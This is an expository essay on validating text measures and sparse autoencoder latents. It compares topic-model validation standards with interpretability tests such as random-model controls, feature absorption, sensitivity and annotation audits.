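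Researchers have many validation methods to choose from and don't agree on which to use, so some have proposed common standards. *ValiTex* (Birkenmaier, Lechner and Wagner, 2023) asks researchers for three types of evidence. Substantive evidence covers the definition of the concept and the reasons for choices such as preprocessing. Structural evidence concerns the model and its output, and external evidence comes from comparing the scores with independent information. A checklist marks each step as recommended or optional for a given method, and researchers should carry out every recommended step or explain why they left it out. In an earlier review, Birkenmaier and colleagues found that published papers stated what type of evidence a validation step was meant to provide for only 9 percent of the steps.

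For topic models, the checklist's recommended steps include reading the documents with the highest shares of a topic and comparing the scores with a hand-coded sample. The comparison would probably reveal a topic that mixes reproductive rights with healthcare. Other parts of the checklist are harder to defend. It recommends coherence metrics, although the 2021 study of NPMI had already shown that they can mislead badly. Predicting outside facts, as Grimmer did with committee chairs, is optional. Comparing errors between known groups is the step that would reveal a false gap between women and men. The checklist recommends it for dictionaries, classifiers and every other method it covers, but makes it optional for topic models.

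Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, propose a shorter form of report for measures based on embeddings, in which papers include "validity cards" that work like a data sheet for the measure. The first card reports whether scores stay the same under small changes to the method. The second compares them with an independent measure of the same concept. The third, which Li and colleagues consider the most informative, reports how well the scores can be predicted from things the measure is not supposed to capture, and whether the scores add anything beyond those. The last two report whether the measure separates clear examples from clear non-examples and whether it predicts the outcomes it should.

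Li and colleagues tried the first and third cards on a score for gratitude in online comments. Across eight versions of the method, the intraclass correlation was 0.85, so about 85 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between comments rather than the choice of version. But the length, style and vocabulary of the comments predicted 78 percent of the variation in the score, and vocabulary accounted for nearly all of that. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the score is confounded with topic. The result is hard to interpret, because people mostly express gratitude with words such as "thanks", so a good measure ought to be predictable from vocabulary. The third card is useful only if the researcher can say which features are irrelevant to the concept. For the invented Senate topic, the obvious choice would be attention to general healthcare.

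Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that had proposed automatic measures of social concepts. Eleven gave good evidence of reliability. Only one fully showed that its scores agreed with an independent measure, and none fully ruled out that the scores reflected something other than the intended concept. Li and colleagues point out that two papers could both report a measure of "ideology" and be measuring different mixtures of things.

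Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues doubt that topic models can have a universal set of validation criteria. Like the political scientists who take the agnostic view, they think a topic model has no single truth to approximate, whereas users of a regression assume that one real process produced the data. They would rather researchers choose checks that suit the study's purpose, explain the choice, and borrow methods from qualitative research. Those methods could include giving a detailed account of how they reached an interpretation, or asking people with first-hand experience of the subject whether the interpretation seems right.

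They also warn against a circular argument. For example, a researcher predicts that women will write more about reproductive rights, finds that they do, and presents this both as support for the prediction and as evidence that the topic is valid. The same result can't show both, because if the topic's validity is in doubt, a result that agrees with the theory may mean only that the topic contains something else women write more about.

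The argument against common criteria is strongest for whole models and much weaker once a researcher has named a topic and wants to report numbers for it. There may be no true set of topics in the Senate posts, but trained readers can mostly tell whether a post concerns the law on abortion or contraception. A comparison with hand-coded posts would therefore be informative for any study that reports attention to a named subject, whatever model it used, and researchers could still add checks designed for their own study. The two sides may not disagree much on this. Birkenmaier and colleagues leave it to researchers to adapt their list, and Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues say they don't oppose shared methods as such.

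When a subject is rare, a random sample for hand coding may contain too few relevant posts. Reproductive rights made up 4 percent of the 2,000 invented posts, so a random sample of 200 would contain about eight such posts, four by women and four by men, which is too few to compare error rates between the two groups. The researcher would need a larger sample, or one with extra posts from the topics where the subject is likely to appear, weighted to correct for the oversampling.

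### Finding a concept with one tool and measuring it with another

If trained readers can apply the definition, a researcher may not need the topic share. Pan and Chen, for example, used topic models only for exploration in their study of corruption complaints in China. Bernhard-Harrer and colleagues similarly recommend using the topic model to form a hypothesis, then testing that hypothesis with a different method.

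This approach can now start with an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use a collection of texts and an outcome, such as speeches in Congress and each speaker's party. They train an SAE on embeddings that represent each text as a list of 1,536 numbers. Then they fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that selects only a few of them. For each selected latent, a language model reads texts that activate it and describes what they have in common.

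Each description is a hypothesis about the texts. For the speeches, one hypothesis was that Republicans more often discuss illegal immigration, and another was that Democrats more often criticize tax breaks for the wealthy. Across the speeches, news headlines and restaurant reviews, 45 of Movva and colleagues' 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of the three other methods they tried.

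Some latents pick out things a topic model would probably miss. Peng, Movva and colleagues list examples in *Position*, including a latent for criticism of congressional inaction. The speeches that activate it share little vocabulary. One speaker says doing nothing is the worst thing Congress can do, and another quotes the saying about evil triumphing when good men do nothing. Not every latent suggests a promising hypothesis, since another responds to people named Katie or Kathryn.

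Peng and colleagues point out that once a concept has a description, someone can read the texts and record which ones fit it. This is the important step for measurement. The annotations replace the latent's activations, so the final measure isn't affected if the latent misses half of the speeches that criticize inaction.

Movva and colleagues prove a result about how much can be lost between the latent and its description. Let Y be the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let Z be 1 for texts on which the latent is active, and let C be 1 for texts that fit the description. The predictive strength of each is the difference it makes to the average outcome:

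S(Z) = |average of Y when Z = 1 − average of Y when Z = 0|

and likewise for S(C). Let m be the smaller of two proportions, the share of texts with an active latent that fit the description and the share of texts fitting the description in which the latent is active. Then

S(C) ≥ S(Z) − (1 − m) / q

where q is the smaller of the probabilities that Z = 0 and that C = 0. Both are usually close to 1, because most latents and most concepts are rare.

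Suppose a latent is active in 5 percent of speeches. Republicans gave 80 percent of those speeches and 50 percent of the rest, so S(Z) is 0.30. If both proportions are 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, and the described concept must separate the parties by at least 0.195. If both are 0.6, the loss could be as high as 0.42, which exceeds 0.30, so the researcher has to annotate the speeches to find out whether the described concept separates the parties at all.

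In the invented Senate posts, annotation would remove the false gap. A researcher might use a topic or a latent to identify reproductive rights as worth studying, then write a definition and apply it to all 2,000 posts. Women and men each wrote 40 posts that fit, so the gap would be zero instead of the six points shown by the topic.

The annotator can still make mistakes. If a language model wrongly marked 5 percent of the general healthcare posts, it would add 8 posts for women and 5 for men, creating a false gap of 0.3 points. At 25 percent, the gap would be 1.5 points. Researchers can estimate these error rates if people code a sample by hand. The high rate of wrong conclusions in the replication that Dell and Rambachan cite came from annotations by language models, so this approach still needs validation. But researchers can now check whether the annotator applied a written definition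 correctly, which people know how to do, instead of asking the vaguer question of whether topic 37 measures reproductive rights. They must still decide whether the definition suits the theory.

The first step also limits what the second can find, because a concept that the SAE or topic model never picks out will not become a hypothesis, even if it is important. If SAEs are as close to topic models as Girrbach and Akata argue, the latents an SAE finds should depend on settings and random starts in some of the ways topics do. This matters less when generating hypotheses than in measurement, where a poor measure produces a wrong number rather than just wasting the researcher's time.

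Using the same texts to find a concept and to test it is also risky, because a latent selected from thousands may predict the outcome in those texts by luck. Researchers can set some texts aside for the test. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes another approach, in which researchers take latents from an SAE already trained on a different collection and test many of them together.

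A real association can be misleading even when the annotations are correct. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from earlier work on Congress, where language about national parks helped predict a speaker's party. National parks are not a partisan subject, but states differ both in how much public land they have and in which party they elect, so members of one party had more reason to mention parks. Even if an annotator marked every mention correctly, the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the parties disagree about parks.

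Xu and colleagues change the regression to find differences within groups the researcher has chosen. With states as the groups, it would subtract each state's average from the latents' activations and from the outcome, leaving only differences between speakers from the same state. It also gives rare groups extra weight. In one experiment, the researchers planted known differences in a collection of bill summaries and made the relevant subjects rare. Their method recovered the differences with an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary regression. This version fails when a difference points one way in some groups and the opposite way in others, so they offer a second version for such cases. Both versions require the researcher to know which groups matter, and neither can correct for a cause that nobody thought of.

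These validation methods work because the concepts are properties of texts, which people can read and annotate. Movva and colleagues can discard the activations because they are studying speeches and headlines. Someone who wants to know what a language model represents can't discard them, because the activations are what they are trying to describe.

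## What validity means when the thing measured is inside a model

Girrbach and Akata make the closest formal comparison between topics and latents. They define a topic model for embeddings and show that searching for its most probable solution leads to the SAE loss. If latents are topics in this sense, the objections to topic names should apply to latents too, and many do. But what counts as an error is different, because a topic share describes texts, while interpretability researchers want to use a latent to learn something about the language model that processed the texts.

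### From a topic model to the SAE loss

LDA is a recipe for producing words. Girrbach and Akata need one that produces a list of numbers:

1. Draw the document's topic shares, θ, from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which take the place of words.
3. For each contribution, pick a topic with the topic shares as the odds. Then draw a direction near that topic's average direction, draw a positive strength, and multiply the two.
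4. Add up all the contributions and some random noise.

The result is the document's embedding. Three assumptions turn this recipe into an SAE.

Girrbach and Akata first assume that each embedding is the sum of very many very small contributions. A few large contributions would make the possible embeddings form clumps, which fits poorly with the SAE's smooth reconstruction error. With many small ones, the total strength s follows a gamma distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers, with shape κ and rate r.

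They also assume that all contributions from one topic point in the same direction. Then only each topic's total strength matters, and the embedding is

h = a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + … + noise

where μₖ is the direction of topic k and aₖ = sθₖ is its total strength. This is the SAE's decoder without the constant offset. The directions are the columns of the dictionary, and the strengths are the latents' activations.

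The remaining assumption is that topics contribute independently given the topic shares, so a strong contribution from one topic makes another's neither stronger nor weaker. This lets the model treat the total strength separately from its division among topics.

Finding the most probable s and θ for a given embedding then means minimizing

‖h − Σₖ aₖμₖ‖² / 2σ² + r s + (1 − κ) ln s + Σₖ (1 − αₖ) ln θₖ

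where σ² is the variance of the noise and the αₖ are the settings of the Dirichlet distribution. If κ and every αₖ equal 1, the last two terms vanish. The strengths are positive and add up to s, so r s is just r times the sum of their absolute values. Multiplying everything by 2σ² gives the SAE loss, with λ = 2σ²r. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of entries, Girrbach and Akata give a similar but rougher derivation, in which the fixed number replaces the assumption of many small contributions.

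This derivation gives the SAE loss only approximately, because two of its steps require different values of κ. Writing aₖ as sθₖ treats the actual division of strength among topics as equal to θ, which is accurate only when κ is large, but the penalty is correct only when κ is 1. For an embedding with two topics and equal topic shares, κ = 1 gives a 41 percent chance that one topic supplies more than 90 percent of the strength. With κ = 100, the division would have a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points, but the loss would contain an extra term, −99 ln s, which penalizes small totals.

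This loss can also be derived from a model without topics. If the latents' activations are independent draws from an exponential distribution and the noise is Gaussian, the most probable activations are the ones that minimize it.

### Are latents themes or control knobs?

Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to explain an embedding, and that single latents may therefore be poorly suited to controlling a model. In a summary for general readers, they write that this explains why SAEs sometimes disappoint as "control knobs".

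The conclusion about control doesn't follow from the derivation, which covers the activations at one place in a model but not what later layers do with them. A tiny network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows why the later layers matter. It takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three hidden numbers: i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output is the second hidden number. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the hidden numbers are (5, 9, 4) and the output is 9.

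A dictionary with the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) rebuilds every activation of this network exactly, with i + j and k as the latents' activations. Setting the i + j latent to zero turns (5, 9, 4) into (0, 4, 4), so the output falls from 9 to 4. If the network output the third hidden number instead, the activations would be the same and the same dictionary would fit them, but zeroing the i + j latent would no longer change the output. The derivation applies equally to both networks, even though the latent affects the output of only one.

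Observing the outputs as well doesn't always help. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that natural activations and outputs generally can't determine the effect of pushing activations in a direction in which they never vary naturally. In the small network, the second hidden number always equals the sum of the other two, so a network that outputs the second number and one that outputs the sum of the first and third agree on every input. But if a researcher sets the first hidden number to zero, the output stays at 9 in one network and falls to 4 in the other. A researcher who has the whole model can calculate how the output responds to small changes, but this requires evidence that the SAE doesn't provide.

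The derivation does support the weaker conclusion that the SAE loss gives no reason to expect that adjusting a latent will control the model's output, although adjusting some latents does. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent would make a good theme, and according to Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that applies validity criteria to SAEs, amplifying it reliably produces text about the bridge.

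In their main experiments, Girrbach and Akata tested whether latents make good themes. They trained SAEs on document embeddings, learned a word distribution for each latent, and merged the latents into topics. With 50 topics, a language model judge found the intruder word 54 percent of the time on average across five text collections, compared with 45 percent for the best of eight other topic models. These experiments measured coherence and diversity and did not involve steering.

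### What changes when the object is a model

Most of the reasons not to take topic names at face value also apply to SAE latents. The SAE loss rewards reconstruction rather than a match with any construct, and the labels come after training. Several descriptions may fit the same examples, and another training run may produce different latents.

The standard of correctness changes when the thing measured is inside a model. The invented topic that mixes posts on reproductive rights with posts on general healthcare is a bad measure of senators' attention to reproductive rights, because political scientists can define reproductive rights without reference to any topic model. If a latent is active on the same mixture of posts, a researcher measuring senators' attention should reject it for the same reason. But for a researcher studying what the language model represents, the latent may be correct,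 because the model may represent the two subjects as one. In that case, the researcher should keep the latent and change only the label "reproductive rights", which is wrong for both purposes. Hand-coded posts can't show whether the model represents the subjects this way, because the coders apply their own concept and not the model's.

Researchers with access to a model can also run experiments that political scientists can't. They can change one word of a prompt and see whether a latent's activation changes, or change the activation and see whether the output changes. Changing the prompt is the sort of test that Borsboom's causal account of validity calls for. Political scientists can't do the equivalent, which would be to raise a senator's interest in abortion and see whether the senator's 2007 press releases change. Changing the activation has no equivalent for topics, because nothing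 a senator does depends on a topic share.

Latents often have no construct behind them. A political scientist who names a topic can take a definition of political attention from earlier work, but a latent's label is often its only definition. Mechanistic Validity gives the example of a latent called "deception", which could stand for an intention to deceive or for surface patterns that are common in deceptive texts. As with topic names, the texts used to choose the label can't confirm it. Better tests would be whether amplifying the latent makes the output more deceptive, and whether an SAE trained from another random start has a similar latent.

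Mechanistic Validity also objects that an SAE creates the things it measures. This is a little too strong, because the directions exist in the model's activation space whether or not anybody trains an SAE. But the space contains infinitely many other directions, and the SAE determines which ones get labels.

### What "represents" and "uses" mean

Let h(s) be a model's activation at a chosen layer for an input s, and let Z be a property of inputs, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. The model represents Z at that layer if a decoder of a stated kind can learn to predict Z from h(s) on new inputs, clearly better than it could without h(s). The kind of decoder matters because a very powerful one could reconstruct the whole text from an early layer and compute Z itself.

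The model uses Z if its output depends on its representation of Z during normal computation. Changing only the information about Z would then change the output accordingly.

The phrase "in the course of normal computation" is there because interventions can have side effects. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing immediately, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region also disrupts downstream regions, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much the silenced region contributes to singing.

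Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, suggests that activations represent a property if they meet three criteria, which she calls information, use and misrepresentation. She regards these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. As used here, "represents" requires only the information criterion.

For information, Harding starts from a standard quantity, the mutual information between property and activation:

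I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before the activation h is known, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Researchers can estimate H(Z | h) with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict Z from activations. The probe's average loss on new inputs is at least as large as H(Z | h). If Z has two equally common values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about Z.

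Harding tests whether a model uses information by intervening on its activations. In one of her examples, the language model BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If BERT does this by using information about whether the nouns are singular or plural, then removing that information should make the two verb forms about equally likely. Removing it is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers extract it, so the intervention has to make every plausible probe less certain. The intervention also has to preserve information about the sentence's grammatical structure, which the same activations may carry.

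The misrepresentation criterion requires that activations can represent the property incorrectly. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if an activation can represent "verb" when the word is a noun. Harding proposes testing such explanations by correcting the activation. If the explanation is right, BERT should then classify the sentence as grammatical.

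Not everyone accepts this criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that correct and incorrect representation don't by themselves explain success and failure. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is as useful as a perfect map to a driver who stays on them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers the criterion redundant for its own purposes.

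With latents, it is useful to distinguish an inaccurate label from a mistake by the model. If the Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on a text about a similar red bridge in Lisbon, either the label is too narrow or the model has mistaken that bridge for the Golden Gate. A researcher who always widens the label can never find the model mistaken, and no text can count against the label. How the model uses the latent can help distinguish the two cases. If the model goes on to write about San Francisco, it probably made a mistake.

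### Readable but never used

In the small adding network, the first hidden number equals i + j, so a probe can read i + j from it perfectly. That number represents i + j, but the network never uses it, because the output depends only on the second hidden number.

Harding wouldn't call this representation, because it fails her use criterion. *Representation in large language models* agrees with her. A map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because people don't use that information when they use the map. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes informational theories, under which carrying information may be enough for representation. Making clear which claim is meant matters more than the choice of word. Knowing whether age is readable from a model's activations is enough for someone worried that they could reveal a user's age,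 but someone worried that the model treats older users differently needs to know whether it uses age.

Such cases also occur in real models. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a language model handles the expertise of its conversation partner. Expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect and began to matter only near layer 36. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers may not carry over to other models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse in image models that count objects. Swapping certain activations in the middle layers changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from those activations.

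An SAE can hide the difference between information that can be read from a network's activations and information the network uses. In the adding network, zeroing the i + j latent lowered the output from 9 to 4. The network adds all three numbers in one step, but someone might conclude from this result that it first adds i and j and then adds k. The intervention worked because the latent's direction, (1, 1, 0), also includes the second hidden number. The label was accurate and the output changed as predicted, but the explanation of the network's computation was wrong.

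### Four claims about a latent

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four claims that people often run together:

- Recoverability: the SAE finds the structure it was meant to find, where someone has specified that structure.
- Semantic interpretability: the description of a latent makes predictions about its activations or effects that rival descriptions don't make.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
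- Behavioral utility: the latent helps with a stated task, taking any competing goals into account.

The table condenses their criteria for evidence. They treat prediction and control separately, but both come under utility here. They give no criteria for recoverability.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic interpretability | A label that rests only on selected activating examples | The description predicts activation on unseen examples, both active and inactive | It survives hard negatives and counterexamples and separates the latent from similar ones |
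| Mechanistic faithfulness | Latents that are active together, or effects without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| Utility for prediction | Correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Good calibration, wider generalization, equal supervision for rival methods, and checks for confounding |
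| Utility for control | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

Recoverability is closest to convergent validity, since both compare a result with a reference. Researchers know the true directions in artificial data. In one such experiment with 128 directions, Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAEs recovered 98.4 percent when they kept 20 entries per input but only 23.4 percent when they kept 50. Researchers can't make this comparison for real language models, because nobody has a validated list of what those models represent. Agreement between two SAEs with different random starts is closer to reliability. Even a matching direction may not be enough, because, as *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, the usual score compares decoder directions,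 while the encoder determines whether a latent is ever active.

Semantic interpretability corresponds to content and discriminant validity. A latent's description should cover the cases in which the latent is active and exclude related cases in which it isn't. When the definition and the measure don't match, a political scientist keeps the definition and looks for a better measure, whereas an interpretability researcher usually keeps the latent and rewrites the description. Rewriting is reasonable, but the researcher then needs to test the new description on new examples.

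Messick and Kane would recognize the question of whether a latent is good enough for a given purpose. Utility resembles predictive validity, but predictive validity counts as evidence about the construct, while a latent can be useful even if its label is wrong. A latent can also help with one task and hurt another. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of information about a text's language. Removing it can help a search engine match documents across languages, but someone who wants a model to answer in Welsh needs to strengthen it.

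Mechanistic faithfulness has no counterpart among the kinds of evidence that Jacobs and Wallach list. Borsboom's account comes nearest because it is causal, but it concerns what causes the scores. On that account, a thermometer is valid if heat makes the mercury rise, regardless of what the rise then affects. A claim that a model uses a property is about how the model's representation of that property affects its later computation.

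Interventions are therefore necessary, and they need controls of their own. If a researcher replaces an activation with an edited SAE reconstruction, the output may change simply because the reconstruction is imperfect. Adding only the intended difference avoids this:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z is the original code and z′ the edited one. The edited activation may still be one that never occurs naturally. A lack of effect is also ambiguous, because a model may carry the same information along two routes. Removing one of them may then leave the output unchanged, even if the model normally uses both.

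## Do interpretable latents capture what the model represents?

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models and of versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the latents of the random versions scored about as well as those of the trained one.

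A latent with a good label and a high interpretability score may reflect a pattern the language model never learned. The label can also fit every example the researcher sees even though the latent doesn't activate on most of the cases the label describes. A second SAE trained on the same activations may not contain the latent.

### Latents of untrained models

A random network can have interpretable latents because it still receives words. The word "small" enters it as the same list of numbers every time, and the random weights scramble that list in much the same way, so an SAE can find a direction for the word. Heap and colleagues' control experiment supports this explanation. They kept a trained model but gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

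Some latents from random networks look interpretable. One was active on "small", and its description mentioned adjectives of size. Another was active on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its description was about people with authority over something.

To see whether training added anything, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In random networks, most latents at every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer. Some latents in the largest trained model responded to many different words and still had descriptions that predicted their activation well, as one would expect if the model had learned something more abstract than words. An average score hides these latents because the trained model also has many that respond to a single word.

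The random networks scored lower among the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained networks. A random network represents the word "small" in the sense used here, since the word can be recovered from its activations. But this is true of almost any network that receives the word, so a latent for a word is little evidence of what training achieved.

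Tests that start from a concept people have already labelled are better than interpretability scores at distinguishing trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes eight kinds of test for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, finds the few latents that best distinguish, for example, biographies of nurses from other biographies, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. The paper compares SAEs for a trained and a random version of Pythia-1B. The trained model's SAEs had only slightly higher interpretability scores but did much better in sparse probing and most of the other tests. The random model's SAEs did about as well as its raw activations or worse.

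Part of this difference comes from the language models rather than the SAEs. An ordinary probe that used all the activations was right 94 percent of the time with the trained model and 84 percent with the random one. The 84 percent also shows how accurate a classifier can be on such tasks just from which words appear.

### Random directions in a trained model

The opposite experiment is to keep the trained language model and randomize part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs of 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values, and only the encoder, which decides when each latent is active, could learn. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random apart from the threshold for activation. In a third, the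 directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 in sparse probing, compared with 0.72, and explained 79 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 85 percent.

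These SAEs are less random than they sound. If a direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, 64 percent (0.8²) of its squared length is fixed and training can set the other 36 percent. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. Even when the directions are completely frozen, the encoder can still learn when to activate each latent, and the interpretability score depends only on that.

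The experiment shows that a score of 0.90 is poor evidence that the latents' directions are the ones the model uses to represent things, since heavily constrained directions score nearly as well. It doesn't show that training an SAE is pointless.

### How many known directions SAEs find

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data.

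When all the directions were equally common, three of four popular SAE designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the directions. In one of these designs, only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps the same number of latents for every input, found 99.9 percent of the directions.

Some things are far more common than others in real text, so Korznikov and colleagues ran a second version in which the most common directions appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

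The explained variance is high partly because some directions appear much more often than others. Their frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8 percent of directions account for about 55 percent of all appearances. An SAE that learns only those directions can already reconstruct a large part of every activation. Topic models similarly miss small subjects, because giving each one its own topic would improve the fit too little.

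How far this result applies to language models depends on how closely they resemble the artificial data. But the test was, if anything, probably too easy in two respects. The data followed the superposition hypothesis exactly, and the SAEs had the right number of latents, which researchers can't ensure for a real model.

### A label that misses most cases

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 messages sent to a company's chatbot are harmful requests. The company wants to find them, and an SAE has a latent labeled "harmful requests".

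| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 300 | 16 | 316 |
| Latent inactive | 700 | 98,984 | 99,684 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The latent's precision, the proportion of its activations that fit the label, is 95 percent. Its recall, the proportion of harmful messages on which it is active, is only 30 percent. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.46.

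Someone who checked ten active messages drawn at random would find all ten harmful about 59 percent of the time. Researchers usually look at the strongest activations, which tend to be the clearest, so all ten of their messages would probably be harmful.

Explanation scoring wouldn't reveal the problem either. In a detection test, a judge who applied the label flawlessly would classify 95 percent of the active messages correctly. The 700 missed requests are rare among the inactive messages, so the judge would also classify 99.3 percent of a random sample of those correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 97 percent.

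The missed cases matter most when someone draws a conclusion from the latent being inactive. A message has a 1 percent chance of being harmful before anyone checks the latent, and still has a 0.7 percent chance if the latent is inactive.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test for such gaps. A language model reads 15 texts that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the proportion of the new texts that activate it. The language model isn't given a description of the latent, so a bad description can't cause a low score.

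They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. People compared some of the new texts that failed to activate a latent with the originals, and rated 79 percent of them indistinguishable from texts that activate it. They gave the same rating to 83 percent of texts that did activate the latent, so the failures were mostly due to the latents rather than the new texts.

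Only 6 percent of the interpretable latents had a sensitivity of 0.5 or below. This is only partly reassuring, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79 percent of the latents they sampled. The excluded latents were either too rare to supply 15 examples or stopped responding when the examples were shortened. The remaining latents may well be simpler than average. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs.

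Sensitivity depends on a latent's examples, but the company in the invented case cares about the label. If a latent labeled "harmful requests" responded only to requests about weapons, the language model would write more requests about weapons, and the sensitivity might be close to 1 even though the latent missed every other kind of harmful request. To catch this, a researcher has to collect cases of every kind the label covers.

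### Why general latents have gaps

An SAE's training objective can cause a latent to miss cases. In *A Is for Absorption*, David Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. They found that a latent for words starting with S might be inactive on a few such words for no obvious reason. This happened because a more specific latent had absorbed the letter.

Suppose an activation for the word "snake" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for snakes. An SAE with a latent for each direction must activate both at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If its snake latent instead points halfway between the two directions, that latent alone, at strength √2, reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore lowers its loss by leaving the S latent inactive on "snake", even though the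 word starts with S. In designs that keep a fixed number of latents active, this lets another latent be active instead.

The same can happen wherever one concept implies another. A latent for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because an algebra latent activates instead, and someone who reads the mathematics latent's top examples would not notice the gap.

Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption by training an ordinary probe for each first letter, then looking for words on which the probe detects the letter but the main latents for that letter don't fully account for it. In these cases, the language model's activations contain the information, but anyone who relied on those latents would wrongly conclude that they didn't.

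When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of latents from about 4,000 to about 65,000, interpretability scores generally rose, but absorption got worse. A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, such as one for "snake". These are easy to describe, but the general latents then fail to activate on some of the inputs they should cover. The exception was the Matryoshka design, whose absorption hardly increased. It learns a series of nested dictionaries so that broad and narrow concepts can each have a latent.

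### Latents and human annotations

A more direct check is to see whether any latent matches concepts that people have already annotated in a collection. Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, did this with an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Experts had annotated the entry criteria of 1,000 clinical trials with 167 attributes, such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse. For each attribute, Shen chose the single latent that detected it best in half of the trials and tested it on the other half. He did the same with the model's neurons and with a dictionary of 65,536 random directions, the same size as the SAE's.

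| | SAE latents | Random directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes with F1 above 0.5 | 58 | 19 | 5 |
| Attributes with F1 above 0.7 | 28 | 4 | 0 |
| Average F1 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The comparison with neurons slightly favors the SAE, because the best of 65,536 candidates will usually beat the best of 4,096 even if they are no better on average. The random dictionary doesn't have this disadvantage, and the SAE still found three times as many attributes as it did. That result is some of the best evidence that SAEs pick out concepts people recognize. It doesn't conflict with Korznikov and colleagues' results, because their SAEs were only partly random and could still learn, unlike Shen's random dictionary.

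Labels for the SAE's latents were also more accurate than labels for random directions. For latents that helped predict whether a trial would be completed, a language model that saw only the label could identify the most strongly activating passages in 46 percent of cases, versus 20 percent for random directions. When Shen included weakly activating passages, the figures fell to 25 and 4 percent.

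Even so, 109 of the 167 attributes had no latent with an F1 above 0.5. Some of these attributes may be spread over several latents, which this test would miss.

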